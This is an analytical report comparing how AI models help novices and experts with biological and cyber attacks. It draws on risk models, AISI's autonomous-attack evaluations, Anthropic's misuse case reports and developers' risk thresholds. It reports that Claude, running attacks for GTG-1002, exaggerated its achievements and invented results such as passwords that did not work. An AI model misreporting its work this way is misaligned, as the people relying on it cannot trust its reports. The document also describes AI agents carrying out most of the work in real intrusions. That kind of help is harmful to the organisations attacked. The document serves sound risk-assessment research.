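*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) compared planning with execution by asking three groups of employees at a British financial technology company to outline a web article and then write it. Web analysts did this work regularly, marketing specialists did related work, and technical staff (software developers and data scientists) did neither. With AI, all three groups produced equally good outlines. The marketing specialists also matched the analysts at writing the article, but the technical staff did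 not.

The technical staff were good at using AI, but they could not tell which parts of its drafts were valuable. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that these staff cut persuasive passages because they preferred plain, direct prose, and shortened articles that needed to be long. One data scientist admitted adding "random stuff" to make the text sound more like marketing. This seems similar to the trouble novices had in the laboratory, although the novices' mistake was trusting bad advice rather than damaging good work.

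A long attack pathway is more like running the Kenyan businesses or writing the article than answering the email. The email needed no specialist knowledge, and a chatbot could produce most of a good answer in one go. An attacker has to choose which advice to follow, act on it, notice when it fails, and build the next step on the result. In work like that, AI has tended to help people who already knew something about the work. The comparison is loose, because a mediocre article is still an article, whereas a pathway with one failed step produces nothing. That probably makes a pathway even harder for people who are weak at many steps.

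*The Cybernetic Teammate* offers a parallel to the specialist who works alone. In its experiment, 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on new product ideas either alone or in teams, and individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. If the same were true of a harmful project, a trained person could use AI to replace some of the colleagues who might otherwise have reported her. But the participants were developing ideas, the kind of work in which AI also brought the technical staff level with the web analysts. A colleague who does laboratory work would be much harder to replace.

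## From one person's gain to total risk

Even if specialists gain more from a model than novices do, person for person, most of the added risk could still come from people with less training, because there are so many more of them. The harm to expect from a group in a year is roughly

*N* × *w* × *s* × *h*

where *N* is the number of people in the group, *w* is the share of them who try in that year, *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm that a success does. If a model changes only *s*, the harm it adds is the group's absolute uplift multiplied by the other three terms. The least certain of these is *w*, since so few people have ever tried.

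### Counting the people who might try

The usual argument for worrying about novices is that there are so many of them. Roughly, if one person in a million would kill millions of people given the chance, there are 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. A biologist would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose the same danger.

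This calculation leaves out the chance of success. Righetti puts the chance of making a known virus in a laboratory at about 20% for a biologist with a laboratory PhD and about 0.1% for someone without a science or engineering degree. On those figures, the American public would produce 0.3 expected successes and the biologists 0.04, so the public would still produce more than seven times as many.

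The calculation also assumes that biologists are no more likely than anyone else to attempt a biological attack. Righetti thinks they are about 30 times as likely, partly because they are more familiar with the idea and have a better chance of success. With that change, the biologists' figure rises to 1.2, four times the other group's, so the head count alone is a poor guide to which group's figure is higher.

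People who want to kill a great many others also may not spend months trying to make a virus, since most of them have easier weapons available.

### Why a long pathway favours powerful attackers

Two years before ChatGPT appeared, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) took up the same question in *Who Should We Fear More*, asking whether the many attackers with few resources or the few with a great deal of power pose the greater biological risk. In their model, an attacker must pass through *N* independent steps (*N* here counts steps, not people). Attackers' power follows a power law, so weak attackers are very common and strong ones very rare. The chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve like the one Wiblin described, with power in place of expertise.

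To see what follows from these assumptions, suppose there are 10,000 weak attackers with a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, 100 middling ones with a 50% chance, and one strong attacker with a 90% chance.

| Steps | Expected successes | Share from weak attackers | Share from middling attackers | Share from the strong attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | Almost none | 22% | 78% |
| 5 | 3.8 | 3% | 82% | 15% |
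| 3 | 23 | 43% | 54% | 3% |
| 2 | 126 | 79% | 20% | 1% |

With ten steps, the single strong attacker accounts for most of the expected successes, even though the weak attackers outnumber her 10,000 to one. Each extra step cuts the weak attackers' expected successes by 90% but hers by only 10%. Removing steps has the opposite effect, so the weak attackers' greater numbers matter more. This example illustrates the two main results of *Who Should We Fear More*, that if an attack happens, the culprit is probably powerful, and that weaker attackers can quickly overtake stronger ones as the number of steps falls.

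Sandberg and Nelson add that if some steps are harder than others, the hardest one is the main limit on attackers. Suppose each weak attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of completing one step. Ten thousand weak attackers would produce at most 0.01 successes on average, even if a model carried out every other step perfectly. An AI system that takes over only the easy steps would not cause the reversal in the table.

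Montague (2023), the microbiologist whose rocketry comparison Olvera borrows, credits Sandberg and Nelson with the view that students and amateur biologists are each a small threat but together make up most of the danger. In their model, that is true only when there are few steps. Montague does note their warning that one very difficult step might overturn the conclusion.

The model puts every attacker on a single scale of power, which works better for comparing an amateur with a state than for comparing an amateur with a virologist. A single number cannot represent someone who is strong at some steps and weak at others, or an AI model that helps only with the steps where that person is weak.

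### Righetti's estimate for three groups

Righetti considers attacks by individuals, or by groups of up to five, who try to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Instead of using an abstract scale, he estimates how many people worldwide have each level of education and at least the $10,000 or so that he thinks such an attack would cost. Then he asks what would happen if an AI system crossed two thresholds. The first is raising the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a moderately difficult virus in a laboratory trial by ten percentage points. The second is helping graduates write an attack plan that security experts score at 7 out of 9, about twice what RAND's internet-only teams scored.

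These are his central estimates, with the figure for today first and the figure with AI second where they differ.

| | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Would also succeed at the operation | 65% | 26% | 26% |
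| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |

He gives every successful attack a 20% chance of growing into an epidemic. He estimates that, without new safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths from about 2,000 a year to 14,000.

Righetti defines the operational figures in the body of his report as the chance of success, though his tables of results label them as the chance of being caught or stopped. He explains that biologists get the higher figure because they have more believable reasons for their activities. Taking the label literally would cut the biologists' share of today's risk from about three quarters to a third and put the yearly risk with AI at about 2.7%, far above Righetti's own total. His summary gives 33% instead of 26% for the two larger groups, but this hardly affects the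 comparison between groups.

The next table is calculated from his central values and is not a result he published. The totals differ slightly from his because he ran simulations that drew each value from a range.

| Group | Yearly epidemic risk today | Yearly epidemic risk with AI | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory PhDs | 0.12% | 0.23% | 12% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 0.03% | 0.69% | 68% |
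| Everyone else | 0.01% | 0.21% | 20% |
| Total | 0.16% | 1.13% | 100% |

A biologist's chance of laboratory success rises by 20 percentage points, twice as much as a graduate's, and each biologist adds about 24 times as much risk as each graduate. But biologists account for only about an eighth of the added risk, because there are 133 times as many graduates.

Science and engineering graduates, who are mostly technical generalists, add the most risk, though they are neither the most expert group nor the most numerous. People without such a degree outnumber them ten to one, but Righetti expects AI to bring only 1% of those people to the point of laboratory success. This is close to Moulange's view that people in the middle gain most, though here graduates add the most risk partly because there are so many of them.

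The number of people capable of an attack grows about elevenfold in Righetti's simulations, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the risk grows only sevenfold. The newly capable people are mostly graduates and members of the general public, who he thinks are less likely than biologists to attempt one.

### What the graduates' share depends on

Righetti asks what would follow if a trial found a ten-point rise for graduates, but does not predict one. Active Site's trial with mid-2025 models found no rise in the share of novices who completed the core tasks. For graduates to add as much risk as biologists whose chances had doubled, their own chance would have to rise from 1% to nearly 5%, assuming they became no more willing to try. If a model instead multiplied everyone's chance by the same number, biologists would account for about three quarters of the added risk, the same as their share of today's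 risk.

Righetti's estimate of 1% for graduates today may also be wrong. In Active Site's trial, 6.6% of the people with only the internet completed all three core tasks. If 6.6% were right for graduates in general, graduates would already account for more of today's risk than biologists do. However, the trial's conditions were easier than an attacker's in several ways, and the 1% also allows for the many people who would give up.

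Nearly half of the total increase comes from his assumption that AI would double the share of graduates and members of the public who try. He reasons that people are more likely to attempt something if they know a tool has greatly improved their chances. That seems plausible, but it should apply to biologists too. He also doubles their chances but leaves their willingness to try unchanged. If their willingness doubled as well, biologists would account for 29% of the increase and graduates for 54%.

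Righetti's 90% range for biologists' willingness, 0.03 to 3 per million a year, is wide enough to change the ranking. Biologists would add as much risk as graduates at about 1.7 per million, and would supply 58% of the increase at 3 per million. Several respondents to his survey gave even higher figures, but he suspects they misread the question.

Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters, made their own estimates with the same model. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. Taken alone, the six experts expected the number of capable people to rise from 75,000 to 350,000, a much smaller increase than Righetti estimated. All the reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning before answering, so their broad agreement with him is weaker support than independent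 agreement would be.

Individual reviewers disagreed much more than the medians suggest. For some quantities, one person's 90% range did not overlap with another's. Righetti's own ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% for the yearly risk today and 0.15% to 13% with AI. Most of the uncertainty is about how many people would try and whether a virus would spread, and errors in those estimates would shift both figures in the same direction. The overlap between his two ranges therefore does not mean that AI might make no difference in his scenario. The sevenfold rise is more reliable than either percentage, provided the ten-point gain for graduates is real.

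Righetti also raised each value separately. Raising only the graduates' laboratory success to 10% keeps expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their willingness to one per million keeps them below 33,000. Raising both pushes them above 100,000. A forecast that considers only capability could therefore be much too low if greater capability also leads more people to try.

### How much harm each group could do

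Righetti assumes that an epidemic started by a graduate would be as deadly as one started by a biologist, and just as likely to take hold. The median expert and the median superforecaster among his reviewers both disagreed that the epidemics would be equally likely to take hold, and gave different chances for each of the three groups.

The assumption matters because a few very large attacks could account for most of the deaths. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, past studies of terrorism with chemical and biological weapons found that an attack killing ten times as many people is about a third as likely. If that pattern holds, attacks of a given size account for about three times as many expected deaths as attacks a tenth as large. The group able to carry out the largest attacks would then matter more than the group that carries out the most attacks. But the pattern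 comes from a small number of mostly minor attacks, and nobody knows whether it extends to an epidemic.

Righetti's second scenario gives some idea of how much this could change the result. He supposes that AI also helps people find a virus with a good chance of causing an epidemic on the scale of COVID-19. The number of capable people stays at 981,000, and the yearly risk of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%. But he raises the average epidemic's death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million, and expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

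He gives this extra help to everyone. Under the same central values, if only biologists could use it, they would cause about 28% of the epidemics but about 61% of the expected deaths. So graduates may account for most of the added risk from known threats, and specialists for most of the added risk from novel ones.

All of these figures leave out larger groups and states, which is why Righetti treats his estimate as a lower bound. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes Nelson and the former US defence official Rebecca Hersman, who complain that the field focuses too much on lone attackers.

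### Who has tried

Biological terrorism has been rare and has killed few people. Righetti cites a count of nine deaths worldwide between 1970 and 2019, five of them from the anthrax letters of 2001. He also cites a database that lists 13 people who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024. About half of them seem to have had a science or engineering degree, although people with such degrees make up less than a tenth of the population in his table. Either graduates are more inclined to try, or people without degrees seldom get far enough to be recorded.

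The two most-cited cases both involved trained scientists, but only one fits Righetti's model. He excludes Aum Shinrikyo because more than five people worked on its weapons. Its failures are weak evidence of how many individuals would try alone.

The anthrax letters do fit his definition of a lone attacker, if the government scientist whom the FBI suspected was responsible. One such case among 150,000 biologists over 25 years is a rate of about 0.27 per million a year, almost the same as the 0.3 that Righetti uses. This match is weak support for his figure because a single case is compatible with a wide range of true rates. Anthrax also does not normally spread from person to person, so the letters could not have started an epidemic.

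The historical record is a poor guide to who is willing to attack, because it consists mainly of people who were also able to. If a pathway has many steps, Sandberg and Nelson's model implies that nearly all successful attackers will be powerful, regardless of what weaker actors want to do. Past attackers' degrees are consistent with that, but they would also be consistent with only scientists ever wanting to attack. Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who mailed bombs, would have counted as a technical generalist, and some of Righetti's sources mention him as someone who might have tried to make a virus if modern biology had been within his reach.

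*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* goes further. It attributes the rarity of past attacks mostly to technical limits and argues that many people would be motivated to attack if the means were widely available. Righetti's evidence supports a more cautious version of this. Most terrorists do not try to kill as many people as possible, and a contagious disease might kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread. But people who act alone have fewer supporters to protect, and a few ideologies favour killing indiscriminately.

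Estimates of the attempt rate vary widely depending on which cases are used. From known biological cases, Righetti estimates about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. Using attempts to assassinate US presidents as a rough stand-in, he gets about 0.1. His figure of 0.03 for graduates lies between the two. The public record probably misses many attempts. For one well-known toxin, it contains about eight US cases this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year had such intentions.

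Attack rates can also change quickly. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and about half of the later attackers had no direct link to a group. But COVID-19 does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or ISIS more interested in biological weapons, even though it showed what an epidemic can do.

People who work in biology tend to see little danger from their own colleagues. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports that most participants in a Swiss project, drawn from more than 30 academic institutes, rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other criminal and terrorist threats. Some pointed out that the 2001 anthrax letters were the only large case connected with research. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* gives a reason to discount such judgements. It reports that discussions of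 misuse keep drifting towards amateurs working at home, while people assume that trained staff in official laboratories are legitimate. The suspect in the 2001 case worked in an official laboratory.

### The sceptics' case, and what has happened since

A reader could still doubt that language models change *s* for anyone. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the published evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) and concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully raise the risk of an attack above what the internet already allowed. They found four studies in which people had used a model to plan an attack. The earliest, with about a dozen students, had no comparison group. RAND and OpenAI found no statistically significant benefit. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but gave too few details for anyone to judge the result.

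Trials that small could easily have missed a real effect, which weakened the review's conclusion. Its better argument was that information is only an early part of the pathway, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. No study had measured how help with information affected those later steps. Peppin and colleagues asked researchers to analyse the whole pathway instead of testing what models know. Four of them worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which had an interest in the answer, but the gap in the research was real.

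Their conclusion about written information no longer holds for newer models, which clearly helped novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial and biologists in Anthropic's. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center now say the most immediate misuse risk is that models lower barriers for inexperienced people, because they can help them read the literature and solve problems in the laboratory.

The argument about practical work has held up better. Active Site has since run the kind of controlled laboratory trial that the review found missing, and its null result supports the sceptics for now, though newer models might do better. Peppin and colleagues also noted that one consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four early studies. This is still partly a concern because Deloitte, which designed the marking scheme for Anthropic's trials with biologists, bought Gryphon in 2024, but Active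 Site and SecureBio have since produced their own evidence.

Righetti's model is one answer to the call for whole-chain analysis, but it relies on judgement at most stages. Even the number of people who could carry out such an attack today is uncertain. Peppin and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 people with the necessary skills and materials, while Righetti's central estimate is 89,000, with a range from 23,000 to 405,000.

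The laboratory result can replace the hypothetical ten-point gain in his model. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate, which is very uncertain, was a 1.42-fold gain at a typical task. If that gain held across all the laboratory work for everyone except biologists, the yearly risk of an epidemic would rise from about 0.16% to 0.18%. If biologists gained as much, the risk would reach about 0.23%, and biologists would account for roughly three quarters of the increase.

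## Cyberattacks, where the model can carry out steps itself

In biology, a model can mostly just advise, because somebody has to grow the cells and assemble the DNA. Most of a cyberattack takes place on computers, which an AI agent can operate. The agent can examine a network, write a program, run it, read the result and try something else, so its user does not have to understand instructions well enough to follow them. The user still has to choose a target, start the agent and decide whether to believe what it reports.

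### The same challenges with a chatbot and with an agent

Two RAND studies show the difference clearly because they used the same challenges. The first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute). In the trial, 157 novices and more technical people had three simulated attacks to complete. Half could use leading models from 2025, and half had no AI.

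On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Novices seem to have gained more, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Almost everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI.

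AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it taught them some basics or encouraged them to keep going, but helped less with the later work. In Active Site's laboratory trial, models also helped people start tasks more than finish them. Refusals also held participants back, and half of those with AI had at least one request refused.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code running two models from early 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the earlier trial had eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

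The second study used newer models and ran them as agents instead of chatbots, so it can't show how much each change contributed. The operators were also researchers, who would recognize a stuck process, and one model saved time by using what another had left on the target system. But the gap between failing in eight hours and succeeding in one is too large for these details to explain. A trial that gives people a chatbot measures how well they can use advice, so it can find little uplift even when an agent could do the whole task for them.

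### A 32-step attack with nobody helping

AISI built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, to test whether a model can carry out a long attack alone. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first complete success, in April 2026. The later results in the table come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

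| Model | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (April 2026) | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 |

Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and the first version of Mythos Preview 22. GPT-5.5 also averaged about 22, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could be luck. However, the later version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial site, in three of ten attempts. The first version had never completed that simulation.

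Small gains in reliability at each step greatly raise the chance of completing all 32. If every step were equally hard, a 30% chance of completing them all would require a success rate of about 96% per step, and a 60% chance would require about 98%.

For a novice, the later version turns the whole sequence into a single step. That step needs a frontier model in the sense defined earlier, because the novice would almost certainly fail it unaided and would probably complete it by running the model. A professional who has 20 hours does not need the model for any of the sequence. The usual claim that novices need help at most steps and specialists need it at very few fits this case better than it fits biology.

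The simulation leaves out several obstacles a real attacker would face. It begins after the attacker has got into the network, it has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Two independent attempts with a 30% chance each would give a 51% chance of at least one success, but on a real network the first failure might alert somebody. A novice would also need access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted.

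Newer models still have difficulty with defended networks. OpenAI (2026) says GPT-6 Astra can find previously unknown security flaws when it has the right tools and access. In tests by the security company Irregular, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It scored 52% for evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

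Bowley (2026) raises another objection in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, calculating from AISI's first results that a human expert would do the job more cheaply, quickly and reliably than Mythos Preview. That may well have been true for a company hiring someone to test its own network. But a novice planning a crime cannot easily hire such an expert, so for them the fair comparison is between using the model and failing.

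Prices also fall as downloadable models catch up. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one attempt at the simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. Across its tests, AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A novice may therefore need a frontier model for a given attack only until open-weight models catch up some months later, although AISI warns that they may take longer to match the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

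### What people still did in real attacks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of skilled attackers delegating their work to a model. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

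Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and what data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage.

The operators had to check those findings because Claude often exaggerated what it had achieved and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. Anyone can catch a false password by trying it, whereas novices in the laboratory trial followed bad advice for weeks. Other false claims took more knowledge to spot, as when Claude presented publicly available information as an important discovery.

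GTG-1002 was well funded and professionally organised. Most of its tools were free and widely used, and it focused its own engineering on software that divided the attack into tasks and tracked them. Anthropic predicted at the time that less experienced groups could potentially do the same.

At the other end of the range, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold model-written ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. According to the report, developing this ransomware would previously have taken years of training. The seller still had to find buyers, and the buyers presumably had to carry out the attacks.

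The same report covers an extortion campaign in which Claude Code acted directly on victims' networks. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* says the campaign hit at least 17 organisations in a month. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that one person could now do what had required a team of sophisticated attackers. His statement is stronger evidence that a model can replace colleagues than that it can replace expertise, because he was describing what a sophisticated person could do.

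A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which reuses an earlier report's title, found attackers of every kind Anthropic had investigated working the way GTG-1002 had. Publicly available software now does much of what that group had to build for itself. One French-speaking activist used stolen access to Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. That is a higher success rate than GTG-1002's, but the two attacked different kinds of organisation, so it does not show that the activist was more capable.

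| Attackers | What the model did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller with basic coding skills | Wrote the software | Sold it |
| Lone political activist | Explored targets, built tools and helped break in | Chose the targets and published stolen data |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group | Nearly all the work in one large theft | Set broad goals, demanded payment and sold data |
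| GTG-1002 | 80–90% of the tactical work | Chose targets, approved each stage and checked results |
| Russian-speaking espionage group | Much of the work, from preparation to sorting stolen data | Made each targeting decision and adjusted the automated system |

The criminals linked to ShinyHunters come closest to the novice who hands everything to the model. Anthropic says they often did not understand the systems they were stealing from and left the details to the model. They were less good at hiding, and one of them exposed his own server's address and several of his passwords.

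Anthropic's cases don't quite support CyberScoop's summary of the 2026 report, which was that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. Anthropic makes nearly the same claim. A third group, in China, included two undergraduates who used Claude to find possible new flaws in security products. They were studying computer engineering, and one had interned at a security company, so they were inexperienced by the standards of a state agency but far from novices. The Russian-speaking group ran a larger and more varied operation than any of the lone attackers.

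Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable, and it sees only people who used Claude and were caught. Nearly all of them used its ordinary models, not the Mythos class, so what they did was possible with a paid account or a stolen one.

### What expertise still adds

In a broader sample, most attackers were still using the model for preparation. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malicious software, before an attack. Only 6.5% had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. However, the share of attackers that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

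Guru and colleagues found that an attacker's technical skill was only weakly correlated (0.28) with the rest of their risk score, which would mean skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in it. But the score measures how worrying a case looks to Anthropic, not whether the attack worked. The sample also leaves out accounts with too little detail to classify. If those included many beginners who made no progress, the true relationship between skill and risk is stronger.

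In their view, GTG-1002, which used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts, stood out because it linked the stages together so that Claude could run them without a person. They conclude that "orchestration" has replaced technical skill as the dividing line. But building such a system also takes technical skill, namely the skill at using AI that the Tsinghua taxonomy separates from knowledge of the subject. That skill matters less as more orchestration software becomes free to download.

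Two comparisons of novices and experts suggest that judging results is harder to hand over to a model. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) studied people working out what a program does without seeing its original code. With AI, novices understood the programs as well as experts did, but checking the model's claims still took an expert's knowledge. The model was least useful for finding security flaws, where its false alarms made people's performance worse. An agent that tries to exploit each suspected flaw would remove many of those false alarms, so this disadvantage may already be smaller.

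The other comparison comes from a 72-hour hacking competition run by Hack The Box, which sells security training. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* counts 958 human teams and 120 teams of AI agents supervised by people. The AI teams' advantage was greatest on challenges of medium difficulty, at 3.89 to one, and was smaller among the top 5% of teams, at 1.69 to one. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32.

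These results broadly fit Moulange's view that people in the middle gain most. The gap narrows at the top partly because teams that already solve most of the challenges can't improve by much. The teams also chose whether to enter with AI, so those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Experts can gain from AI even if their chance of success at each target stays the same, because they can attack more targets. The estimates of total risk from biology mostly concern people making one long attempt, but for cyberattacks the formula also needs a term for the number of attempts each attacker makes. If people supplied 10–20% of the effort in GTG-1002's campaign, each operator accomplished five to ten times as much as they would have alone. At that ratio, a professional who had time for two targets a month, and broke into half of them, would go from one success a month to between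 five and ten. A trial that measures only the chance of completing one attack would show no uplift for her.

### Counting the steps that need a person

Once a model can carry out a whole sequence of steps, it is more useful to count the steps that still need a human than the steps where a human needs help. In the attacks that Anthropic describes, people mostly still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money or influence. Some of those steps require expertise, especially on a well-defended network where a mistake gives the attacker away, while others require only a motive. As fewer steps require expertise, novices and professionals become more alike, and the remaining difference is whether they can notice when the agent has gone wrong.

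Biology would move in this direction if robots did the laboratory work. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, a reliable automated laboratory might have helped many of the people who had a workable plan but failed to assemble DNA. It would not have helped people with unworkable plans unless the model had also planned better.

An attack using an automated laboratory would also require more human work than a cyberattack does. Somebody has to obtain the materials, load the machines and repair them. An attacker who owned the equipment would need those skills or a colleague who had them, and one who rented it would have to get past the staff of the company that ran it. Somebody would still have to handle something physical to carry out the attack.

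Laboratory work would also be slower. Claude made several requests a second at the height of GTG-1002's campaign, so it could fail and try again almost at once. Cells take days to grow however good the robot is, so a model working in a laboratory would have far fewer chances to correct its mistakes.

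## How developers' risk thresholds treat novices and experts

OpenAI and Anthropic use capability thresholds to decide when a model's help with biological weapons is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. These thresholds depend on who the model would help and whether the threat is known or novel. Both companies have one threshold for helping people with basic training make a known threat, and another for help with dangerous new ones. Neither has a threshold for helping a specialist make a known threat, though OpenAI had one until 2025.

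### OpenAI's first scale

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models from low to critical by how much they helped with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A "low" model was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A "medium" model helped experts create a known threat. A "high" model let people with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, create a threat, or let an expert develop a new one. A "critical" model let anyone create a known threat, let an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carried out the whole process itself through connected equipment.

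The scale therefore ranked helping experts with known threats below helping beginners. OpenAI's reason was that "experts already have significant domain expertise and reputation". An expert who could make the weapon anyway gains little from a model, but some specialists are stuck at a single step. OpenAI does not explain why reputation matters. Presumably people with careers to lose are less likely to attempt an attack, though the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was a senior scientist.

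In 2023, OpenAI's examples of "medium" help were tacit knowledge, information about particular suppliers, and plans for distribution. So OpenAI already had in mind an expert who needed help outside her own field.

However, the medium level did not oblige OpenAI to do anything. The company could release any model whose risk was medium or lower after safeguards. It would therefore record that a model helped experts with known threats, but would not withhold the model for that reason.

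### What the 2025 version dropped

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model reaches High if it gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which is closer to a technical generalist than to a person with no training. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if it can complete the full process of making a biological threat with connected equipment and no human help.

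OpenAI says it removed the lower levels because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". That is fair for the medium level, which never stopped a release. The two remaining levels require OpenAI to have adequate safeguards, before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one.

The drawback is that a model can help experts for some time without reaching any level. The planning help that Deep Research could give experts in February 2025 matched the old definition of medium, but two months later the framework no longer had a level for it.

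OpenAI also dropped a rule that restricted releases. Under its 2023 rules, a model was "high" risk if it let an expert develop *any* novel threat, even a weak one, because OpenAI saw this as "a leading indicator for catastrophic new threats". OpenAI could not have released such a model without reducing the risk to medium. Under the 2025 wording, a model that helps an expert make a mildly dangerous new agent, but does not help novices, crosses no threshold. Losing this rule seems more serious than losing the medium level, because the rule gave an early warning that OpenAI had to act on.

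Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate precautions, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing models above medium risk. This change is smaller than it sounds because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model that would have been high-risk without them.

The 2025 definition of High also fixes the baseline at the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. A model can therefore reach High without helping anyone more than last year's models did. The fixed baseline keeps a series of small improvements from going unnoticed. If each of five successive models raised a novice's chance of success by 30% over the one before, no single increase would look alarming, but together they would raise the chance 3.7-fold. The drawback is that a High rating does not show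 that an attacker needs that particular frontier model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, also mentions experts. It sorts models into three tiers, and the upper two closely follow High and Critical. Tier 1 covers models that offer minimal advantage over a search engine, but also models that give minor uplift or lower barriers to experts. One example is step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. A novice might struggle to use such guidance, but it might be all a biologist needs to attempt an unfamiliar procedure, so the lowest tier can include models that remove an expert's only obstacle.

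### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's levels

Anthropic defines two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as undergraduate science degrees, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and deploy it. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of novel weapons. The test for CB-2 is whether a well-resourced team using the model could go from design to deployment without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

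Anthropic's CB-2 is narrower than OpenAI's Critical level in one respect. CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace an expert, while Critical concerns whether it enables an expert to make something new. If a model greatly improved the chances of a team that already had a world-leading specialist, it might count as Critical but not as CB-2.

| Who the model helps | Threat | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI's legal tiers | Anthropic |
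|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Known | Medium | None | Tier 1 | None |
| People with basic training | Known | High | High | Tier 2 | CB-1 |
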